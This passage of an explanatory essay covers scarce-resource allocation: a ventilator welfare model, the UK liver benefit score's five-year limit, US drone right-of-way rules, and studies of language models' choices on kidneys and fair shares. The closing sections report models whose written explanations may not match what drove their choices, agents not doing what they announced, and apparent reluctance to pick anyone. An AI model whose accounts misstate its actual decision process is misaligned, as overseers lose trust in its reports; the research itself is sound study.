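*v* = (1 − *ρ*(*v*)) × *m* + *ρ*(*v*) × *w*

where *ρ*(*v*) is the weight on the worst off, which rises from 0 to 1 as *v* does. The equation has exactly one solution for each allocation, and the planner picks the allocation with the highest *v*. In their main illustration *ρ*(*v*) = *v*, which gives *v* = *m* ÷ (1 + *m* − *w*).

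The model assumes that patients are either weak or strong and that a ventilator multiplies everyone's chance of survival by the same factor. A ventilator therefore always adds more to a strong patient's chance than to a weak one's. Under these assumptions, either treating the strong first or treating the weak first is at least as good as any other allocation, so the planner only has to compare those two.

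Take 100 patients, 18 of them weak, with the same chances as before: 0.1 or 0.5 without a ventilator, and twice that with one.

| Ventilators | Who goes first | Expected survivors | Lowest chance | Welfare *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Strong | 72.8 | 0.1 | 0.447 |
| 60 | Weak | 65.6 | 0.2 | 0.451 |
| 30 | Strong | 57.8 | 0.1 | 0.391 |
| 30 | Weak | 50.6 | 0.2 | 0.387 |
| 10 | Strong | 47.8 | 0.1 | 0.347 |
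| 10 | Weak | 43.8 | 0.1 | 0.327 |

The weak go first with 60 ventilators and the strong go first with 30, because the weight on the worst off changes with the supply. In both cases, putting the weak first reduces expected survivors by 7.2 and raises the lowest chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2. This is worthwhile if the weight is above about 0.42. The weight equals welfare, which is about 0.45 with 60 ventilators and 0.39 with 30. The order switches at 44 ventilators.

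Echenique and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for every level of supply. The strong go first if the share of weak patients is above the threshold, and the weak go first if it is below. The threshold rises with supply. In this example, it is about 16% with 30 ventilators and 20% with 60, and the 18 weak patients make up a share between the two.

The threshold cannot exceed the share of patients for whom there is a ventilator. Once the weak outnumber the ventilators, as in the last two rows, at least one weak patient has a chance of 0.1 whatever the planner does. Treating the weak first then saves fewer lives without raising the lowest chance. Echenique and colleagues call this the crisis region, where the strong go first whatever the other numbers are.

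That result depends on how the model measures the position of the worst off. Ten weak patients double their chance of survival, but the lowest chance stays the same because eight others get nothing. If the planner drew lots among the 18 and counted their chances before the draw, each would have about a 0.16 chance of survival. Welfare would then be 0.342, much closer to the 0.347 for treating the strong first.

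The assumption about ventilators also matters. When the weakest patient gains more than the strongest, as B gains more than C does in the single-dose example, efficiency and concern for the worst off can favor the same patient, and scarcity is no reason to abandon the sickest.

Someone also has to choose *ρ*. If *ρ* were *v*² instead of *v*, it would still rise from 0 to 1, but the strong would go first even with 60 ventilators, by 0.543 to 0.529. The model shows how to apply a changing weight consistently, but not how fast that weight should change.

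It doesn't establish the direction of change either. Echenique and colleagues derive their rule from an axiom they call increasing inequality aversion: if society prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one, it must still prefer the unequal one when everyone's welfare shrinks in proportion. They also work out the opposite axiom, under which the worst off get more priority as welfare falls, and find examples in education. During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, Indonesia gave scholarships to its poorest students, and in 2021 the United States barred states from cutting spending per pupil faster in high-poverty schools than elsewhere. They suggest vaccination could follow the same pattern, prioritizing the most vulnerable while immunity is low and efficiency later. A planner could therefore use the first axiom for ventilators and the opposite one for vaccines in the same pandemic.

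## What happens when a disputed choice is written into a rule?

A planner who uses Echenique and colleagues' formula still has to choose *ρ*, which sets how much the worst off count. The UK's formula for allocating livers contains a similar choice about how many years of a patient's future survival to count. In the United States, people are arguing over the wording of a proposed regulation that would determine whether a drone or a small aeroplane should give way.

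### Scoring a patient for a liver

Until 2018, the UK matched livers from deceased donors to patients region by region. Since 20 March 2018, a national scheme has ranked adults across the whole country. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims: more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. These aims can conflict because the patients who will die soonest without a transplant may not live as long after one as other patients would.

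The British Liver Trust, a charity that helped the health service consult patients about the scheme, describes three goals that the designers considered. Under "need", the sickest patients go first. Under "utility", the liver goes to whoever would live longest after the transplant. Under "benefit", it goes to the person whose life it would extend the most. The Trust points out that a different person would get the liver under each goal, and the designers chose benefit.

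When there is a single dose for the three casualties, a rule based on need gives it to B, and a rule based on utility gives it to C, who has the best chance with the drug and the most years left. A rule based on benefit can give it to any of the three, depending on how many years of survival the rule counts.

The liver scheme measures benefit with a Transplant Benefit Score. When a liver becomes available, a program calculates each eligible patient's score for that liver:

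1. It estimates the patient's survival without a transplant, using information such as recent test results.
2. It estimates the patient's survival with this particular liver, which also depends on the donor's age and medical conditions.
3. It counts only survival within the next five years, and subtracts the first estimate from the second.

The patient with the highest score gets the offer. The ranking can change from one liver to the next because the second estimate depends on the donor.

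Both estimates are curves showing the chance that the patient is still alive after each length of time. If *S*₁(*t*) is that chance at time *t* with the liver and *S*₀(*t*) is the chance without it, the score is the area between the curves:

score = ∫₀⁵ (*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)) d*t*

If a patient had an 80% chance of being alive throughout the five years with the liver and a 30% chance without it, the score would be 50% of five years, or 2.5 years. The program counts in days, so the highest possible score is about 1,826.

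Statisticians fit the curves to past patients' records by estimating a baseline curve, then calculating how far each characteristic moves a patient above or below it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that they updated these estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussions in two committees, the scheme set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer. The factor was statistically significant, so the decision to exclude it was not based on the data alone.

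The score ranks patients only for livers from donors who died after brain injury, which make up about half of all donated livers. When a donor's heart has stopped, the nearest transplant centre gets the offer and its doctors choose the recipient. Children and people whose livers have suddenly failed are on separate, faster lists.

The program also sends about one liver in ten, chosen at random, to patients with "variant syndromes", conditions that justify a transplant for reasons other than chronic liver failure or liver cancer. Waiting time sets the order within this group. It does not count for other patients because, according to the Trust, research found that it did not help achieve any of the three goals.

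Even the patient with the highest score receives only an offer, which doctors can decline if the liver is unsuitable. The median patient who received any named offers had two, and one patient had 34.

### Why five years matters

Suppose an older patient would live one year without a liver transplant and 12 years with one, while a younger patient would live three years without and 30 with. The transplant would add 11 years to the older patient's life and 27 to the younger patient's. But if a rule counts only the first five years, the older patient gains four years and the younger patient gains two, so the older patient gets the liver.

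If the limit were doubled to ten years, the older patient would still lead, by nine years to seven, because both would outlive the limit. The younger patient gets the liver only if the limit is above 14 years. Real survival curves fall gradually, so a longer limit would have some effect before it reached 14 years, but a modest extension could still leave many rankings unchanged.

A limit has the same effect on the robot's choice. Each casualty's score is the gain in the chance of survival, multiplied by the years left or by the limit, whichever is smaller:

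| Most years counted | A | B | C | Who gets the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | A |
| 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.75 | A and B tie |
| 20 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | B |
| 40 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | B and C tie |
| No limit | 5.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 | C |

A's score stops rising at 5 when the limit reaches ten years, because A has only ten years left. B catches up at a limit of 12.5 years, because 0.4 × 12.5 = 5. B's score stops rising at 12 when the limit reaches 30 years, and C catches up at 40 years, because 0.3 × 40 = 12.

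With a limit of ten years or less, the rule credits all three casualties with the same number of years. It then ranks them the same way as a rule that ignores years and maximises the gain in survival. A designer could describe it as a life-years rule without noticing that life-years no longer affect the choice.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, attributes the liver scheme's five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. A forecast of survival 25 years ahead would have been much less reliable than one for the next year. There is also an ethical case for a limit, since it stops a young person's long life expectancy from outweighing an older person's urgent need. But the score gives no weight to years beyond the fifth, and a shortage of data does not show that those years are worth nothing.

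### Fewer deaths and older recipients

The patient organisations accept that fewer people now die while waiting for a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's figures are more mixed. Among adults who joined the list between March 2014 and March 2017, before the scheme existed, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Among those who joined after it began, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. The two-year figure was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since.

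These comparisons between periods can't isolate the effect of the score. The scheme introduced national sharing at the same time as the score, and the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the scheme. Between late March and early July 2020, centres could give a liver to any patient they considered suitable instead of the one the program named.

Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly. This is some reassurance that the scheme did not send livers to people too ill to benefit. But most of the life-years the scheme aimed to add would come later, so first-year survival is weak evidence of whether it achieved that aim.

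For livers that the scheme allocates, the age mix of recipients differed between periods by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.00066), while the median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56. The age mix also changed for transplants from donors whose hearts had stopped, although the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.039). The score does not allocate those livers, so it may not account for the whole shift. Doctors may also have used them to help patients who had been passed over under the score.

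According to a 2024 modelling study that the patient organisations quote, livers moved from younger to older patients, and death rates became equal across age groups. The study examined how age affected the score by combining the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh with synthetic data and comparing people aged 25 to 49 with people aged 60 or over. Both groups had the same median score on the UK's standard scale of liver disease severity.

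| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Predicted survival after a transplant is almost the same for both groups, partly because the five-year limit leaves out later years, when younger people would be more likely to survive. Nearly all of the difference in the score comes from the first row, where the model predicts that younger patients will live much longer without a transplant, so they appear to gain less from one. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for joining the list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill first.

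If those predictions are right, the scheme is working as its designers intended, because people who can wait are waiting. Equal death rates across ages would then count in its favour. But the researchers warn that short follow-up and biases in waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate. If the model overestimates how long young patients can survive without a transplant, extending the limit would not fix that error, which would need a separate correction.

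### The patients' objections and the review

The patient organisations published their statement in April 2025 for a review of the scheme, and 103 people signed it within a week. They argued that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger patients, and asked for a review of how the score weights age. They also said the weights were unclear, and recommended independent review and a public explanation of the calculation.

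The organisations also object that the score measures survival and leaves out how patients live while they wait, a problem that would remain even if every prediction were accurate. One patient, who had a transplant at 39, had waited over three years and by the second year was too ill to work or do much except nap on the sofa. Another, with a variant syndrome, described itching so constant that sleep was almost impossible. The organisations want quality of life to affect who gets a liver, although they accept that it is hard to measure across different diseases. To include it, someone would have to decide how much relief from years of itching counts against a lower risk of death.

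The reviewers had to reconsider the scheme's goal as well as its performance. According to the British Liver Trust, putting the sickest first would be easier to understand and would match most national schemes, but some recipients might not live as long afterwards. Putting utility first would get the most life from each liver, but the sickest patients would be more likely to die waiting, and survival after a transplant is hard for doctors to predict. Ranking patients by benefit is a compromise between the two, and the Trust considers it the hardest of the three to check.

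The Trust expected a final report by summer 2025. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe, who had co-written the study of age and the score, would lead the implementation with Lisa Mumford. The announcement did not include the committee's decisions or the date they would take effect, so it leaves open whether the five-year limit will stay.

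### When a drone meets a silent aeroplane

US rules generally require commercial operators to keep their drones in sight unless they have a waiver. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules called Part 108 for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, mostly at or below 400 feet.

Under the proposal, right of way between a drone and a crewed aircraft depends on whether the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position. Many aircraft do this with a transmitter known as ADS-B Out. The FAA also plans to approve cheaper portable devices for the same purpose. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises the proposal as a presumption that the drone has right of way, with four exceptions. In the notation used for the care robots, it looks roughly like this:

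```
when PathsConflict then CrewedGivesWay
  unless (broadcasting or busyAirspace
          or usingAirport or densestArea)
  then DroneGivesWay
```

Here *broadcasting* means that the crewed aircraft is using ADS-B Out or an approved alternative. *busyAirspace* is Class B or C, the controlled airspace around busy airports. *usingAirport* covers taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, and *densestArea* is the highest of five population-density categories.

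According to the National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-spraying pilots, the proposal would also give drones in "shielded areas", such as within 50 feet of a power line, priority even over aircraft that broadcast. The FAA's summary does not mention this provision, but Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* also describes it. The association called it the most dangerous part of the proposal for pilots who work at low altitude, including firefighters, police and ambulance crews.

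An advisory committee that included the drone delivery companies Amazon Prime Air and Wing had already recommended a similar priority in 2022. The AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and pilots, objected at the time that the recommendation ignored how crewed aircraft operate near the ground.

### Who should have to see whom?

Aviation Week's *Viewpoint*, an opinion piece, defends the rule by arguing that a drone can reasonably give way to an aircraft that broadcasts, because the drone can use the signal to locate it. If an aircraft doesn't broadcast, its pilot has to look out for drones instead. The rule also gives pilots a reason to buy a transmitter, and wider use would make everyone easier to find.

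But a pilot may not see a drone in time either. The Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA) points out that the drones would not transmit ADS-B themselves, so a pilot's ADS-B receiver would give no warning of them (General Aviation News, 2025). The proposal requires lights and visible markings on drones, but a pilot would still have to spot them while flying low, perhaps while spraying a field.

A priority rule can prevent a collision only if the aircraft that must give way detects the other one. For example, a drone that can detect only broadcasts has no electronic means of finding a crop-sprayer that does not broadcast its position, and the crop-sprayer has no electronic means of finding the drone. Giving one of them the right of way does not change this, though it does determine who has broken the rule if they collide.

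The proposal would require drones to detect silent aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that this confuses two risks. Population density affects how many people a falling drone might hit, but it is a poor guide to how likely the drone is to meet another aircraft. A crop-sprayer, for example, may often fly where few people live. CSIS wants drones to carry independent detection equipment wherever they have a meaningful chance of meeting silent aircraft.

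That equipment is hard to provide. AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* describes a February 2026 report on the problem by the Government Accountability Office. Some aircraft might not transmit their position, including gliders, agricultural aircraft and some helicopters, and much of the technology for detecting them is still too heavy, expensive or prone to interference. ADS-B generally works better than other sensors alone. Combining it with them could improve safety, but the extra equipment adds weight and complexity.

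Each side therefore wants the other to bear more of the cost. Some drone manufacturers told the FAA that even the limited detection requirement was unrealistic, and wanted more crewed aircraft to broadcast their positions. Private pilots' organisations replied that many older aircraft could not reasonably be fitted with transmitters, and that newcomers should pay for avoiding existing aircraft.

The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided that the cost and burden made this "not tenable", as quoted in AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. The proposal instead makes broadcasting voluntary but takes priority over drones away from most pilots who don't broadcast. An owner who can't afford a transmitter wouldn't have to buy one, but would have to give way to drones that may be very hard to see.

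How serious this is depends on how often the two kinds of aircraft would meet. AOPA (2025) accused the FAA of misunderstanding how many crewed aircraft operate at low altitude. Better traffic counts could settle that part of the dispute, but not whether existing users of the airspace should keep their priority when a new industry wants to share it.

### What the comments changed

The FAA received about 3,100 comments on the proposal, and more than half discussed right of way. Many people thought that rules that varied by area would cause confusion, and many doubted that crewed aircraft could give way to drones in practice. Many others supported wider use of transmitters, and some thought that requiring them on all low-flying crewed aircraft was the only workable way to prevent collisions. A smaller group opposed any such requirement and wanted drones to detect crewed aircraft instead.

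After two meetings with drone manufacturers and industry associations, the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days in January 2026. It said it wanted more comments on right of way and on making aircraft electronically visible, but all seven of its questions were about electronic visibility: which portable devices existed, how soon they could reach the market, what standards they should meet, and what other technology could serve the same purpose. The FAA would still consider earlier comments on right of way, but it would disregard new comments unrelated to its questions.

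Many organisations nevertheless restated their positions. AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking* reports that AOPA wanted drones to avoid all crewed aircraft, including those without a device, and that the EAA insisted the safety of crewed aircraft "must take precedence". Drone companies emphasised systems that could work together and expand quickly, and some warned against broad requirements to detect silent aircraft. Portable devices drew more agreement, and many on both sides saw them as a useful near-term step.

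Choosing which aircraft have priority does not provide a plan for how drones and other aircraft will communicate and avoid each other. AVweb's *GAO Flags Gaps in Drone Airspace Safety* reports that GAO auditors found the FAA had no sufficiently detailed plan for this. They recommended clear responsibilities and measurable technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

The FAA sent its final rule to the White House for review in July 2026. Five days later, the rule's contents were not yet public, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). AVweb reported that the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline. The right-of-way clause was therefore still a proposal at that point, and the final version could keep, change or drop it.

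### A number and a sentence

Crop-sprayers and glider pilots could see how the disputed choice would affect them by reading the proposal's sentence about who gives way, and they could object before anyone had to obey the rule. The liver scheme's designers also stated their main goal openly, but the scheme did not state that a 30-year-old might have to be sicker than a 65-year-old to get an offer. That result came from combining the five-year limit with predictions about survival on the waiting list. Researchers had to run the model on hundreds of patients to measure it, and the scheme had been allocating livers for seven years by the time the patient organisations made their joint objection.

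A parameter is also easier to change without public attention. The scheme's statisticians could update its estimates, and its committees could remove the effect of being an inpatient, without rewriting its stated aim. This can be useful when a model turns out to be wrong, but it also makes mistakes harder to notice. In September 2019, an untested software change affected how many patients appeared in the liver rankings, and it stayed in place for eight days.

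The liver scheme, however, has years of results, while the argument over Part 108 concerns encounters that mostly have not happened yet. Readers can tell from the proposal that a pilot must give way, but not how many collisions the rule would prevent or cause.

The regulation also has technical parameters. Someone must define the most densely populated category and set the standard for an approved portable device. If the standard excludes cheap devices, fewer pilots will buy one, and drones will have priority in more encounters, even if the sentence about who gives way stays the same.

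## What do language models do when no rule is given?

The people who designed the liver scheme chose its five-year limit, and patients could eventually find that limit and object to it. If a hospital instead asked a language model which of two patients should get a kidney, without giving it a rule, the model's answers would still follow some default pattern, which could differ from what the public would choose. Three studies have looked for such defaults by giving models questions that people had already answered. Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna of Pennsylvania State University worked on all three, so the studies are not independent checks on one another.

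### Blame and the last kidney

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked whether models hold patients responsible for illnesses they helped to cause, and whether this affects who gets treated. In the paper's scenario, patients A and B both need the only available kidney, and whoever does not get it will probably die within a year. The patients are alike except that B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly, which can damage the kidneys.

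In the first set of scenarios, A has already been chosen because of B's habit, which B either continued or gave up after the diagnosis. Respondents rate B's responsibility from 1 to 5. Chan and colleagues asked people the same questions in 2024. Hosseini and colleagues asked 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta. Seven of these models can answer directly or after extended reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. Testing those seven both ways gave 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every scenario ten times.

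| B is responsible for | People | All models | With extended reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Missing the transplant | 3.56 | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

In the second set, the respondent gives the kidney to A, to B, or to one of them by random draw. B has now given up the habit, is unlikely to relapse, and has the same prospects as A. People chose A 67.6% of the time and B 3.2%, leaving about 29% for the random draw. The models chose the random draw in 82.6% of trials. They also rated deciding by B's habit as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

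The models blamed B about as much as people did, but seldom gave B lower priority because of it. The exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose A and never chose at random, and GPT-5.4-mini, which chose B in about 20% of trials. Two hospitals using different models could end up with opposite policies on smokers without either having decided on one.

The scenarios also varied what B could have known about the risk. People's answers barely changed, but when B neither knew about the risk nor could easily have found out about it, the models' average rating of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 to 2.08 out of 7, and the share of trials in which they chose A fell from 24.2% to 7.5%. Bad advice, whether from a person or an AI agent, had much the same effect as no information.

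Extended reasoning raised ratings of B's responsibility for the kidney failure by 0.36 points and for missing the transplant by 0.56 points. It also raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a stable commitment to fair procedure that deepens with reasoning. However, two models account for most of the increase in random choices. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose A in 32.8% of trials without extended reasoning and 1.7% with it, while GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five models chose A in at most 5% of trials in both conditions, so their rates could not fall much.

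The models' written explanations fit the fairness reading better. In 279 trials, a model rated B highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of these trials, its explanation acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. But a keyword search classified the explanations, and a model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice.

Two checks suggest that the models' default of choosing randomly is less firm than 82.6% implies. The models had answered all the scenarios in one long conversation. When they saw each question alone, random choices fell to 64%, so earlier answers seem to have reinforced later ones. The second check, on five of the models, replaced "decide randomly" with "decline to choose". The share choosing the new option was 59.1%, still a majority but down from 79.3% for "decide randomly". Some of the models' apparent support for a lottery may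 therefore be reluctance to pick anyone.

The models are not wrong just because they differ from the public. Persad and colleagues reserve lotteries for roughly equal candidates, and A and B have equal prospects. Whether they are equal in every way that matters depends on whether past behaviour should count, which is a value judgement. Nearly a third of the people did not choose A either, and the sample was mainly Western and educated. Matching a majority would not prove a model right. Critics objected to the Seattle dialysis committees because they applied common opinions about who deserved treatment.

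### Age, drinking and dependents

When patients differ in more ways, models seldom leave the choice to chance. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first test used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis, or number of dependents.

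Most models, like most people, favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models disagreed about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer. Each model's answers also varied less than the public's. An average of 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority choice across the 14 pairs. When the team gave one model the same pair repeatedly, between 0.2% and 6.2% of its answers differed from its usual one.

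A second experiment showed how the models combined these features. It used eight patient profiles that varied in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day), and health (healthy or with skin cancer in remission). Respondents compared every pair. The 289 people tended to put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse.

Some models came close to a lexical order, with either age or drinking first. The published win rates imply that DeepSeek-R1 chose the younger patient about 96% of the time in the 16 of 28 pairs where age differed. Llama 3.3 chose the lighter drinker about as often when drinking differed. People made more trade-offs, and sometimes preferred a 70-year-old to a 30-year-old heavy drinker who had had cancer.

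Nobody had written these priority orders down, and they could change without anyone editing a rule. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked drinking habits first when the conversation included their earlier answers, but ranked age first when it did not. An engineer who removed earlier answers to save money could change who gets the kidney.

The team also used cases that had divided people in earlier research. When one patient was better on every count, over 90% of people usually agreed, and so did the models. In the contested cases, most models often went against the majority. They gave more weight to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. Counting working hours comes close to judging social worth, which the AMA's code rules out.

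Finally, the team repeated the first experiment with a coin toss as a third option. People used it in most scenarios, but models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku tossed the coin most often, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

### Why the same habit counts in one study and not the other

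Heavy drinking counted against patients in the earlier study but usually not in the one by Hosseini and colleagues. They explain that the earlier study's patients differed in features commonly treated as relevant to allocation, whereas their own differed only in blame. In their scenario, patient B has stopped drinking and has the same prospects as patient A. The earlier scenario gives only the number of drinks, so the models may have taken drinking as a sign that the transplant would do less good.

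A further test gives this explanation some support. In a scenario about hip replacement, smoking did not cause the illness but raised the risk of infection after surgery. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the non-smoker in 85% of these trials, although it always chose at random when the smokers needed a kidney or lung cancer treatment. But across all the models, they chose the non-smoker 23.3% of the time for hips and 16.0% for kidneys, a difference that chance could explain.

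The two kidney studies also used mostly different models, so the newer models may simply choose at random more often. But if the explanation about prospects is right, one sentence in a patient's file could make a model draw lots instead of choosing a patient.

### What share would a model accept?

In the kidney studies, the model allocates a scarce resource, as the triage robot does. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the model a claimant, like a drone competing for a flight path. The model plays one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. The prompt gives each piece's value to that pirate and lists the pirate's share, then asks either whether the share is acceptable or whether the pirate wants to swap with someone.

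In one of their examples, the pirate values the whole treasure at $241. The pirate's share is a jacket and a rum barrel, worth $58 together to the pirate, who values the other three shares at $17, $73 and $93. Economists have several formal tests of whether such a share is fair. Below, *v* is the value the pirate puts on something, *S* is the pirate's own share, *T* is any other share, *M* is the whole treasure and *n* is the number of claimants.

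| Criterion | What it requires | Does the $58 share pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | No other share is worth more to you: *v*(*S*) ≥ *v*(*T*) | No, two shares are worth more |
| Proportionality | You get at least your fraction of the total: *v*(*S*) ≥ *v*(*M*) ÷ *n* | No, a quarter is $60.25 |
| Envy-freeness up to one good | Removing some single item from any share you envy ends the envy | Yes, the $93 share falls to $53 without its diamond, and the $73 share to $25 without its silver brick |
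| Proportionality up to one good | Adding some single item from another share would give you your fraction | Yes, the silver brick alone would add $48 |
| Maximin share | You get at least what you could guarantee yourself by dividing everything into *n* piles and taking the worst one | Yes, the best possible worst pile is worth $57 |

An allocation meets a criterion if every claimant's share meets it. Envy-freeness is the strictest criterion, and it guarantees proportionality because a share worth at least as much as each of the other three must be worth at least a quarter of the total.

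Han and colleagues compared seven models with 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada, who had answered the same questions. The researchers counted a refusal to swap as accepting the share. To distinguish the criteria, they tested the three weaker ones with cases in which the respondent's share failed a stronger criterion, as the $58 share does. The table gives the percentage of shares that each group or model accepted.

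| Respondent | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Proportional up to one good | Envy-free up to one good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 66.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 81.7 | 58.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 97.1 | 64.0 | 19.3 | 21.3 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74.2 | 40.7 | 12.3 | 15.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2 | 55.3 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.8 | 52.7 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 12.1 |
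| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.3 | 48.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100.0 | 47.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4.2 |

People and models ranked the criteria in broadly the same order, but most models distinguished between them much more sharply. Envy-freeness best describes the strictest models when they can see every share. The middling figures for proportionality combine two situations. Most models accepted a proportional share when they were shown only their own and could not check for envy, but when the other shares were visible, the more advanced models often rejected a proportional share because someone else had more.

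The question also affected which criterion a model used. Han and colleagues had another language model label the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4. When the models could see only their own share, they relied on proportionality in 75% to 100% of cases. When asked whether to swap under an allocation that was not envy-free, they reasoned mainly about their own gain in 65% to 97% of cases. So a designer who asks "Do you want to swap?" instead of "Is this acceptable?" may unknowingly change the standard of fairness a model applies.

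Models and people also differed in which swaps they made. When a swap would benefit both sides, models made it in 80% to 85% of cases and people in 47.5%. When a swap would help the other pirate but leave the respondent worse off, people made it in 17.1% of cases and six of the seven models never did. Some of those people were probably being generous, though others may have misread the numbers.

Strict standards can cause problems, because there is often no envy-free way to allocate items that can't be split. Han and colleagues warn that a model negotiating for someone might turn down a deal the person would have accepted. They tested reactions to fixed shares, not bargaining, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

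The single dose is an extreme case. If A, B and C all want it, no allocation is envy-free or proportional, because two of them get nothing. Giving it to any of the three still passes all the weaker tests. Removing the dose would end the envy, and adding it to either loser's share would satisfy that loser. The worst of three piles made from one dose is always empty, so the losers get no less than that. These criteria therefore give no reason to choose one casualty over another. A lottery is envy-free before the draw, when all three have the same chance, but not afterwards.

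### Training models on people's choices

One remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the desired answers. Dickerson and colleagues used 40 kidney decisions from each of 132 people, training four smaller open models on each person's first 30 decisions and testing them on the last ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 58.0% of the choices before fine-tuning and 76.7% after. A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases using a short series of questions, correctly predicted 77.6%.

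After training, the models tossed coins, which none had done before, but usually not in the cases where people did. More than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not toss a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

Adding examples to the prompt worked no better. With 20 of one person's decisions as examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting that person's next 20 fell from 60.5% to 57.2%. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82.4%, so the examples did contain a usable pattern.

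Training on the treasure questions worked even less well. Han and colleagues found that Phi-4 mostly learned to repeat the most common human answer, and that Gemma-3's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. They suspect the existing collections of human answers are too small. Even if a model learns the typical answer accurately, a single answer cannot represent people who disagree with each other.

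### From answers to actions

These models answered questions about invented patients and pirates, and an agent with tools, a deadline and longer instructions might behave differently. Hosseini and colleagues cite research in which models' stated values differed from their choices in specific scenarios. Gemini agents in the dining philosophers game also did not always do what they had announced.

The answer "decide randomly" shows this gap clearly, because a model can choose it without drawing lots. If a robot's language model had to make the draw itself, it might name a casualty without randomising. Dickerson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models failed to randomise their moves in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

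Their own results include a hidden tie-break of this kind. When the conversation contained no earlier answers, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no consistent preference between young heavy drinkers and old light drinkers whose health was the same, and chose whichever one the prompt called Patient A. A robot that did the same would give its dose to the first casualty on its list, unless its designers had programmed it to break ties at random.

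## Do fixed rules settle the value question or only move it?

A robot that gives its dose to whichever casualty the prompt lists first is following a priority rule that nobody chose. Its designers could replace that rule with one they had thought about and written down, but they would have to decide who should come first, which people disagree about.

### The case for deciding in advance

The argument for fixed rules has four premises:

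1. Some choices leave no time to deliberate.
2. An agent that faces such a choice without a rule may help nobody, or may choose by accident.
3. A rule written beforehand can produce an answer in time.
4. People can debate the rule in public before anyone is hurt, apply it to everyone alike, and explain it afterwards.

Supporters conclude that designers should fix a rule before the agent needs it.

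The Bristol robot illustrates the second premise, since it often saved neither stand-in when it had time to save one. The third holds only if the robot can detect the facts the rule mentions and the rule covers every case. A ranking that leaves A and C unranked would not be enough. The fourth does not depend on speed, so it also supports written rules for donated livers, where doctors have more time than a robot at a crash.

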